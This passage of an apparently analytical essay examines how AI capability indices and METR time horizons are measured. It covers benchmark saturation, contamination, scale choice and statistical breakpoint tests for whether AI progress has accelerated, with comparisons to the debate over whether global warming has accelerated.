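| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) | 0 |
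| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

The scores of older models hardly changed, while those of models released around the same time as GPT-5 rose toward GPT-5's score. The index's rate of increase from o3 to GPT-5 was 18.6 points a year in the early version and 9.5 in the later one, even though the models and dates were the same. An analyst who had used the early version to report a burst of progress in mid-2025 would have had to cut the estimate by about half.

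These changes came from refitting, from new test results, and from Epoch AI no longer listing each setting of a model separately. Mordi, in a short news report, describes the new rule as taking each model's strongest result across settings. The published intervals do not cover such revisions. For example, the 90% interval for o3 in September 2026 is 145.3 to 148.5, which excludes its earlier score. A trend claim based on the ECI therefore needs to name the version, and it is safer if it holds in more than one. Anthropic's own index, the AECI, can't serve as another version because it adds internal benchmarks.

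### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person instead of inferring it from other models' scores.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

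METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step, and lets it attempt every task several times. For each model, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the length of the task. The horizon h is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and β is its steepness. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.7, a model should complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), here about 33 minutes.

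Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To get the interval for each horizon, METR refits the curve to every resample from the cluster bootstrap described earlier and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, the interval covers roughly two years of progress. The METR researcher who wrote the note, a main author on the original study, did not know whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5.

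The interval is wide because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. The original study had about 170 tasks, and by the time of Opus 4.5 too few of them were longer than two hours. Most of the longer ones also lacked human completion times. This matters less for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, and a twofold error at one end barely changes the slope of a line that covers so many doublings. Over a single year, with only about two doublings, the same error could raise the apparent pace by half.

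### METR's tests of its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalising steep curves, a common technique called regularisation, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. The shallower curves lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

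An error that inflates only the newest models' scores looks like acceleration. Suppose the true doubling time is 7 months, but the latest model's time horizon is measured as 25% too long. The measured doubling time would be 6.4 months over the last two years and 5.1 months over the last six months.

METR then varied other assumptions and watched what happened to Claude Opus 4.6, at the time the model with the longest horizon.

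| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Standard method, but counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjustment for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better performance shortens the 50% horizon. Strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which pushes its 50% point toward longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on held-out tasks used the same steepness for all models.

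Noise in the human times creates a subtler bias. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Overestimates are common among the tasks with the longest recorded times, so a model that completes a "20-hour" task may have done work that takes a human 10 hours. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the times, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizons from zero to 60%. The noise hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so this bias too mainly affects the newest models.

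The horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2 from the first row of the table to the last, equal to seven or eight months of progress at the long-run rate. METR concludes that reasonable choices mostly leave a model within its published interval. This is true, but as much because the interval is wide as because the choices have little effect. For a test of acceleration, it matters more that several of these errors have the same sign and grow toward the end of the series.

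### A new set of tasks

METR also changed the tasks. Most of the tasks used to determine the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so in early 2026 METR moved from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1 (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). By March, models had nearly exhausted the new version too, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, notes that version 1.1 added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones, and produced a doubling time much shorter than the old estimate of seven months. METR has kept the old series, which runs from 2019 to November 2025, alongside the new one, so the two can be compared on the models that appear in both. If the logarithm of the new horizon minus that of the old one rises with release date, the change of tasks accounts for part of the speed-up. The new estimate could still be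 right, because the longer tasks may have corrected an old underestimate.

The change of tasks and the correction of March 2026 almost cancelled out for Opus 4.5, whose horizon went from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 4 hours 53 minutes. One model's results aren't enough to tell whether the slope changed.

METR's page also has a dated log of additions and corrections. Climatologists keep similar histories for weather stations, because they need much less statistical evidence to identify a sudden shift in the readings when it coincides with a recorded station move than when its date is unknown.

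### Other changes of instrument

A score measures a model together with its scaffold and settings. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one for each model. This is fair to models that work best with different tools, but it means both better scaffolds and better models raise the trend. Many of the outside results in the ECI come from tests that used different scaffolds for different models.

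The inference budget, the amount of computation a model may use while answering, affects its score. In the early version of the ECI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended reasoning, 138.3 with a budget of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and 139.2 with 64,000. The three-point gain required no new model and equals two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a budget of 32,000 tokens added 4.4 points. If evaluators give each new generation a larger budget, part of the trend comes from the larger budgets. That part belongs in an estimate of what AI systems can do, but measuring how fast the models themselves improve requires comparing them at equal budgets.

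Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall what it was supposed to work out. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score rises from p to c + (1 − c)p. With a tenth of the questions leaked, a model that deserves 50% gets 55%, which on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 is worth 2 ECI points. A model that deserves 10% gets 19%, and that is worth 7.5 points. Leaks therefore distort the hardest benchmarks most, and those are the ones that measure the frontier. (The full index dilutes the effect, because it draws on many benchmarks.)

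The standard check is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. METR does a similar check by comparing public and private tasks. About 15% of its tasks are public, and for most models leaving them out changes the horizon by no more than 10%. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few long machine-learning tasks of a type at which the model is especially good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A few tasks can therefore make it look as if a leak has affected a model's score, or hide the effect of a real leak.

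Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that solves 90% of the problems scores 81%, and one that solves 50% scores 45%. On the scale just used, the stronger model loses 7.5 points and the weaker one 2, so a faulty key makes progress look slower as models improve. The headline *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* suggests that errors can be common in a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although not every error makes a correct answer count as wrong. Correcting the key removes the distortion if all models are rescored, but it adds a false jump on the day of the correction if the new key is applied only to models tested from then on.

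### The scale problem

Even if evaluators eliminated every one of these faults, a difficulty would remain, which *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) discusses at length. Saying that progress has sped up means saying that the steps have become larger, which requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements. Temperature in degrees has this property, but a test score mostly shows which of two models is better, not by how much.

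The same five results can support different conclusions depending on how the score is expressed. For an invented benchmark on which the best model improves every year, the score could be expressed as a percentage, as the odds of a right answer against a wrong one, or as the logarithm of those odds.

| Year | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.14 | −2 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
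| 3 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 88% | 7.4 | 2 |

In percentages, progress speeds up and then slows down. In odds, the gain over the last two years is more than seven times the gain over the first two. In log-odds, which the ECI's formula uses, progress continues at a constant rate. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and no further testing on this benchmark could show which scale is right.

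Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal spacing comes from the choice of an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines with a floor and a ceiling, which fitted the data equally well, with both explaining about 87% of the variation. In practice the two curves give the same broad picture, and Lewis considers the choice between them a smaller problem than the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

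Time horizons are measured in a fixed unit, but equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in capability. Lewis points out that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would have added more than the entire previous history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady growth in ability. The ECI fits this account. When it began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so the ECI's straight line and the horizons' steep curve are largely the same trend on two scales.

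A smooth change of scale can curve a trend gradually but can't create a sharp bend. A sharp bend requires the scale itself to change at some level of ability, which Lewis thinks may have happened in 2024. Benchmarks released since then separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which the new reasoning models excel. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short software actions to longer tasks. If both scales shifted toward the new models' strengths at the same time, the fact that both show faster progress would be weaker confirmation of a speedup than it seems.

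Lewis calls this far from conclusive, and the ECI's slope parameter is meant to correct for benchmarks that separate models more sharply. But it can't correct for a change in which skills the benchmarks test, so that part of the argument still holds. Models that trail the frontier offer a possible check. If the scale is distorted at a certain level, a developer that reaches that level a year late should appear to speed up a year late. If progress itself changed, developers should speed up at about the same date, or as soon as they adopt the new methods.

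### Scales with a meaning outside the test

One response is to tie the scale to something outside the models, such as the time people take to complete a task, which can be measured independently. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of earlier ones, whereas adding a model to the ECI can change existing scores. A horizon also has a true zero, so a doubling has a definite meaning.

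METR's horizons apply mainly to self-contained software tasks, and they are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between models' success and the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours of work. The length of a task also depends on who does it, and METR says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter. Multiplying all human times by the same factor would shift the whole trend line without changing the doubling time, but a factor that varies with task length would change the doubling time too. This could happen because METR relies on estimates most often for long tasks.

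Another approach rates what each question demands. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate about 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as spatial reasoning or scientific knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and beyond, with written descriptions of the levels. On the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Its score therefore has a concrete meaning and doesn't shift when new models are added. The separate scales would also reveal a tilt toward reasoning that a single index hides. But the first set of questions has none rated above 5, a level recent models have passed. The levels may also be unevenly spaced, since nothing guarantees that the step from high school to undergraduate knowledge equals the step from undergraduate to graduate.

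Human time is the stronger of the two for trend claims, provided that analysts state the result as a doubling time for a named kind of task and not as the growth rate of intelligence. Some comparisons don't require an evenly spaced scale. If one developer reaches a given score in March and another reaches it in December, the second is nine months behind on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Analysts therefore need only a ranking of models to tell whether the gap between developers, measured in months, is widening or closing.

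## What benchmark saturation does to a trend

A benchmark is saturated when several models answer nearly every question correctly, and it can then no longer be used even to rank models. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction. The trend becomes misleading before saturation, because the score curve starts to flatten long before it reaches 100%.

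### One steady trend on two tests

Suppose the best model's ability rises by one logit every year. A logit is the unit of log-odds used in the item response formula, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The first test has 100 separate questions, all equally difficult. The second has ten-step problems, and each step is as hard as one of those questions. A model gets credit for a problem only if it gets all ten steps right.

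| Year | Ability (logits) | Separate questions | Gain (points) | Ten-step problems | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | | 0.1% | |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 28% | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 62% | 33 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 83% | 22 |

On the separate questions, progress appears to surge and then slow. (If the record had begun three years earlier, at 5%, the yearly gains would first have grown from 7 points to 23.) On the ten-step problems, there seems to be no progress until year 3, and the largest gain comes in year 4, when progress on the separate questions appears to be slowing. Two analysts looking at the same models in the same year could wrongly report a slowdown from one test and a breakthrough from the other.

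### Why precision collapses near 100%

Converting percentages to log-odds straightens the first curve, but it can't restore the precision lost near the top. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). One more logit of ability raises the score at a rate of p(1 − p), the slope of the S-curve at that point. Dividing the first by the second gives the standard error of ability:

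SE(θ) = 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

The quantity under the root is the test's information about ability. Each question contributes 0.25 when the model gets half of them right, 0.10 when it gets 88% right, and only 0.018 at 98%. With 100 questions, the standard error grows from 0.20 logits in year 1 to 0.75 in year 5, which is equivalent to growing from about two months of progress to about nine. Keeping the original precision in year 5 would take about 1,400 questions. This loss of precision isn't visible on a graph of percentages, because the standard error of the score itself shrinks from 5 points to 1.3.

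The score rises by 3.3 standard errors between years 1 and 2 but by only 1.1 between years 4 and 5, although the underlying improvement is the same. If the pace of improvement had doubled in the last year, the model would have scored 99.3% instead of 98.2%, a difference of about one question. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so they lose information more gradually, but by the end nearly all the remaining information comes from a handful of questions.

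Errors in the answer key also do the most harm on those last questions. If 5% of the key is wrong, scores can't rise above 95%, and the apparent yearly gains in the example shrink to 0.92, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.38 logits. An analyst can add a ceiling to the fitted curve but can't tell from the top scores where it lies. A score of 93% fits both an ability of 4 under a 95% ceiling and an ability of 2.6 with a perfect key, and only an audit of the key can show which is right.

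### Sudden abilities

The pattern in the ten-step column was the subject of an old dispute about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of "emergent abilities" (unrelated to emergence in the climate sense), where small models performed a task at chance level and larger ones abruptly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. Over 92% of the cases they counted in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved gradually with model size.

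A model that gets each step right with probability q completes k steps with probability qᵏ, which stays close to zero until q is high. A small test makes the rise from zero look even more abrupt. With 50 ten-step problems, the models in the table would solve about 0, 2, 14, 31 and 42.

Wei answered that people often need exactly correct answers, since a nearly correct sum is of little use. This is a fair point about usefulness, but in making it Wei conceded the point about ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a stronger reply in 2024. They compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under measures that give partial credit. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points and found that some runs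 learned a skill while others did not. A jump from one model to the next can therefore come from a gradual rise in the chance of learning the skill.

Real jumps are still possible, but an all-or-nothing test is poor evidence for one. These experiments compared models of different sizes, not different release dates, but the arithmetic of qᵏ is the same for both. Calling a leap from zero an acceleration requires first scoring the same models on a measure that gives partial credit.

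### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

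In log-odds, that is a rise of nearly 7 logits. But a model scores 97.6% by missing one problem out of 41 or 42, and the 95% interval for 41 right answers out of 42 runs from 87% to 99.9%. Even if the launch score were exact, the rise could be anything from about 5 to 10 logits. The launch score is uncertain too, because 5% of such a small test is about two problems. It also predates the audit that corrected 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some of the rise may come from repairs to the test.

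Despite these problems, we can still conclude that scores rose, because no plausible error could turn 5% into 87%. The series can also show when each developer passed a middling score such as 50%, where the test was most informative, and so how many months apart they were. It can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the summer of 2026, or measure any later model that is better than GPT-6 Astra.

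Solving every problem at least once is weaker evidence of AI capability than the benchmark score. A system with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The number of problems solved at least once therefore rises with the number of attempts, even if the models stay the same.

Whether a test is saturated can also depend on the setup. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard harness, the software through which the model plays (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The benchmark is therefore saturated under OpenAI's setup but still close to its most informative point under the standard one.

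### METR's update of November 2026

Time horizons saturate less visibly because a number of hours has no upper limit, but the supply of long tasks is limited. In March 2026, none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed this interval to the suite being nearly saturated. The interval is lopsided in the way a limit on task length would produce. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

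When METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, recent horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so exaggerated task lengths do not fully explain the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader set of measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and warned in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". They also presented diagnostics for the time horizon and a modelling method called MCI. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom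 America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on The Information, gives the main estimates: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

An independent reanalysis of earlier METR data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The new figure is just below that range, but the difference can't be read as an acceleration because both the tasks and the analysis changed between the two estimates. Comparing single models is just as unreliable. An increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But if Opus 4.6's horizon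 was really 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 2.4 months, and if it was 66 hours, the horizon has shrunk.

The long-run rate is better supported. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and change the doubling time too.

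The scale is also uneven in the middle. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the easy stretch roughly between early 2023 and late 2024, so the standard plot probably overstates progress in those years. Correcting for this would make a later acceleration look larger, the opposite of what most of the errors at the top of the scale do.

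METR's new judgment tasks have the reverse problem. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A count of zero useful designs gives a starting point but no rate of improvement, and it could stay at zero through several generations of improving models before rising abruptly. Grading the same designs on a scale would show the improvement earlier.

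### Scores as lower bounds

Statisticians call a reading censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. When they fit a model, an ordinary reading contributes the probability of the observed value, while a censored reading contributes the total probability of all values beyond the limit.

Suppose the analyst in the example trusts no score above 95%, or 3 logits. Entering the last model's ability as exactly 3 gives a fitted slope of 0.8 logits a year and makes progress falsely appear to stall at the end. Entering it as "at least 3" allows the fitted line to have the true slope of 1. But that entry is also consistent with slower or much faster progress in the final year, so it removes the bias without recovering the lost information. Dropping the saturated models is worse, because it removes the strongest models and keeps weaker ones from the same date.

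A perfect score needs the same treatment, since its log-odds are infinite. The model in year 5 would get all 100 questions right 16% of the time. With 95% confidence, such a result shows only that the model's ability is above about 3.5 logits.

METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not find one. METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Because the test gave only a lower bound, the results were also consistent with a much larger advance, and METR relied partly on further evidence from Anthropic.

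### Overlapping tests and open-ended measures

Adding a harder test restores the lost precision if some models take both tests while both are informative. In the example, evaluators could add a second test of 100 questions, 3 logits harder than the first. The models of years 3 and 4 score 88% and 95% on the old test and 27% and 50% on the new one. Together, these scores give the difference in difficulty between the tests with a standard error of 0.31 logits, or about four months of progress. If the evaluators wait and link the tests with the year-5 model alone, the standard error is 0.79 logits, or more than nine months of progress, and the linking error carries over to every later score.

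New benchmarks are also poorly calibrated at first. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because so few models do well on them. Even so, their index, which combines benchmarks, accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's (logged) time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark with enough data. Combined scores can also still separate models after individual benchmarks have saturated. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score has an error of at least 1.4 points, so a 2-point gap is only about one standard error of the difference. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the ranking depends partly on which benchmarks are not yet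 saturated.

Another option is a measure without a maximum, such as the time or money a model needs to reach a fixed standard. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. That difference would remain visible if both scored 100%. However, speed is not the same as ability, and a faster chip also increases speed. The length of the tasks a model can complete is closer to what people want to know, but measuring it requires a supply of long tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

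### Tests chosen because models fail them

Developers of a new benchmark usually want current models to do badly on it, and often discard the questions that a leading model can answer. This can make scores rise later even if models don't improve. Suppose the developers start with 200 problems. The model never solves 100 of them, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. The developers run the model once and keep only the problems it fails, which are the 100 hard ones and about 50 of the others. Its score on the new benchmark is therefore 0%, but on a second run it would solve about 25 of the 150 problems, or 17%. If the next release is only as good as this model, the published chart will still show a gain of about 17 points.

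Rerunning the screening model and starting the series from its second result removes this error. The benchmark is still tilted toward that model's particular weaknesses, so an equally able model with different weaknesses can score higher.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems from 652 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other AI systems solved none. Announcements of solved problems seldom mention the failures. This design corrects that defect because every system attempts the same list and all the results count. But problems that AI had solved by August were ineligible, so the series had to start near zero. The first scores also hardly distinguish the systems. If two equally able models solve two problems between them, one model will have solved both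 about half the time.

The selection also happens across benchmarks, because evaluators retire tests when models score near 100% and replace them with tests on which models score near 0%. Scores on each new benchmark still have their steepest rise ahead, so steady progress would produce an apparent surge on one new benchmark after another. To avoid this, evaluators can choose tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on model performance, such as a fixed number for each range of human working time, and run older models on them too.

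## Testing whether progress has accelerated

Acceleration is harder to detect than growth because the analyst has to split the series and compare two slopes. This is true even on a sound scale, with tests that stay the same and are far from saturated.

For a long series of evenly spaced readings with independent noise, the cost of splitting is

SE(slope change) = SE(slope) × 0.5/[λ(1 − λ)]^(3/2).

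SE(slope) is the standard error of the slope when one straight line is fitted to the whole series, and λ is the share of the series before the breakpoint. The multiplier is 4 when the breakpoint is in the middle, 7.8 when only the last fifth of the series comes after it, and 18.5 when only the last tenth does.

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year with a standard error of 0.7, so the rise is 20 standard errors from zero. If the pace doubled halfway through the series, the change would be 5 standard errors from zero and still easy to detect. If it doubled in the last tenth, the change would be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, and most analysts would miss it. The data are weakest for recent accelerations, which are the ones people most want to know about.

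### Testing at a known date

The simplest model of an acceleration is a line that bends at a breakpoint τ:

y(t) = a + b·t up to τ, and y(t) = a + b·t + c·(t − τ) after it.

The slope changes by c at τ. The two pieces must meet there, so an analyst who suspects a level shift should fit two separate lines instead.

The test is easy if the analyst chose τ before seeing the data. The analyst divides the estimate of c by its standard error and declares a change if the result is above about 2 or below about −2. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HadCRUT, a British record of global temperature. The planet warmed by 0.0187°C a year from 1970 to 2012 and by 0.0286°C a year from 2013 to 2023. The difference is about 1.5 times its standard error of 0.0065, short of the 2.007 the test requires.

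For two separate lines, economists often use the Chow test, which asks how much better two lines fit than one. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the formula

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/k] / [S₁/(n − 2k)].

S₀ is the sum of squared deviations from the single line, S₁ is the sum from the two lines, n is the number of readings, and k is the number of coefficients that may change. The test is much weaker if the analyst picks the wrong date. In one of Zivot's simulated data sets, a coefficient triples halfway through 200 observations. F is 374 at the true date, 11 at a date 50 observations too early, and 18 at a date 50 observations too late.

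### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of a possible acceleration, so the analyst tests every possible breakpoint and keeps the one with the largest test statistic. The largest of many statistics tends to be large even when nothing has changed, so this search needs a higher threshold. Andrews (1993) calculated the higher thresholds in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum with the same title, recalculated them with ten times as many simulations. The old thresholds were too low for models in which eight coefficients may change, so a test designed to give false alarms in 5% of cases gave them in 8.4%.

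The thresholds below are for the 5% level in large samples. The statistic is k times F, and the search covers the middle 70% of the series.

| Coefficients that may change | Date fixed in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| Two (such as level and slope) | 5.99 | 11.72 |

For a single coefficient, the square root of the statistic is the number of standard errors, so the search raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.95 standard errors. In about a third of cases, an analyst who searches but keeps the old threshold will report a change that never happened.

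Andrews's table assumes explanatory variables without a trend, so it does not apply exactly to a line whose slope changes over time. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore calculated their own threshold. They simulated 100,000 temperature series with the observed noise and no change in slope, searched each one for its best breakpoint, and found that 5% gave a statistic above 3.108. To exceed that threshold, the warming rate after 2012 would have had to be 107% higher than before. The observed increase was 53%.

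The search leaves out both ends of the series because a slope based on two or three readings can take almost any value. An acceleration that began last quarter would fall in the excluded part. *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) presents a test for such cases, which works even if only one observation follows the change. It checks whether the newest stretch of data departs further from the old pattern than earlier stretches of the same length did. Short AI series have too few earlier stretches for this. If ten record-setting models came before the suspected change and three came after it, the earlier data contain only eight overlapping groups of three. Even if the newest group is more extreme than all eight, the result isn't significant at the 5% level.

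### Repeated looks and chosen start dates

Analysts of AI progress tend to rerun their tests whenever a major model comes out, and each rerun is another opportunity for a false alarm. Medical statisticians calculated this risk in the 1960s for doctors who check a clinical trial while it is still running. With a threshold of 1.96 standard errors at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one look, 14% after five evenly spaced looks, 19% after ten, and 25% after twenty. To keep it at 5%, the analyst needs a threshold of about 2.41 for five looks and 2.56 for ten. These figures are for the average of a growing sample, not the slope of a trend, but the same problem affects any test that people repeat until they get a significant result. Analysts who report that AI progress has accelerated seldom say how many earlier tests found nothing.

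Testing several measures has a similar effect. If an analyst tests four independent indices at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will falsely show a change is 19%. Testing only for speed-ups, not slowdowns, also makes a speed-up easier to declare. Beaulieu and colleagues tested for both faster and slower warming, because people who test only for faster warming usually do so after seeing signs of it in the same data.

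The estimated growth rate also depends on where the series starts. Ho and colleagues normally use data from 2023 onward, which give an average rate of 0.55 units a year on their original capability scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When they add the sparse data from earlier years, the rate falls to 0.42 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46). The two intervals barely overlap, although they describe the same frontier, so the choice of start date adds uncertainty that neither interval includes.

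An analyst can avoid all these problems by writing down the series, start date, breakpoint and threshold, and then testing only on models released afterwards. For example, an analyst who began to suspect an acceleration in November 2026 could treat it as a hypothesis and test it on models released in 2027. The disadvantage is that this could easily take a year or more.

### Has global warming accelerated?

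Climate scientists have debated whether warming has accelerated, using much longer records. Beaulieu and colleagues searched four global temperature series that run to 2023 and found a change around 1970 in each, but none since. When they ignored autocorrelation in HadCRUT, one of the four series, they also found changes in 2000 and 2012. They rejected that fit as invalid because the deviations from it were strongly correlated.

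They did not conclude that warming had continued at a constant rate. The year 2023 was far hotter than their trend predicted, in the top 1% of outcomes under their model, but one extreme year is weak evidence of a change in slope. They also calculated that if the rate rose by about 35% around 2010, the change would become detectable around 2035.

In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reported in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* that warming had already accelerated. They used the same breakpoint search and still found no significant change in the raw temperatures, even with 2024 included. They then removed the estimated effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and variations in the Sun's output. In all five adjusted temperature series, they found a breakpoint in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence.

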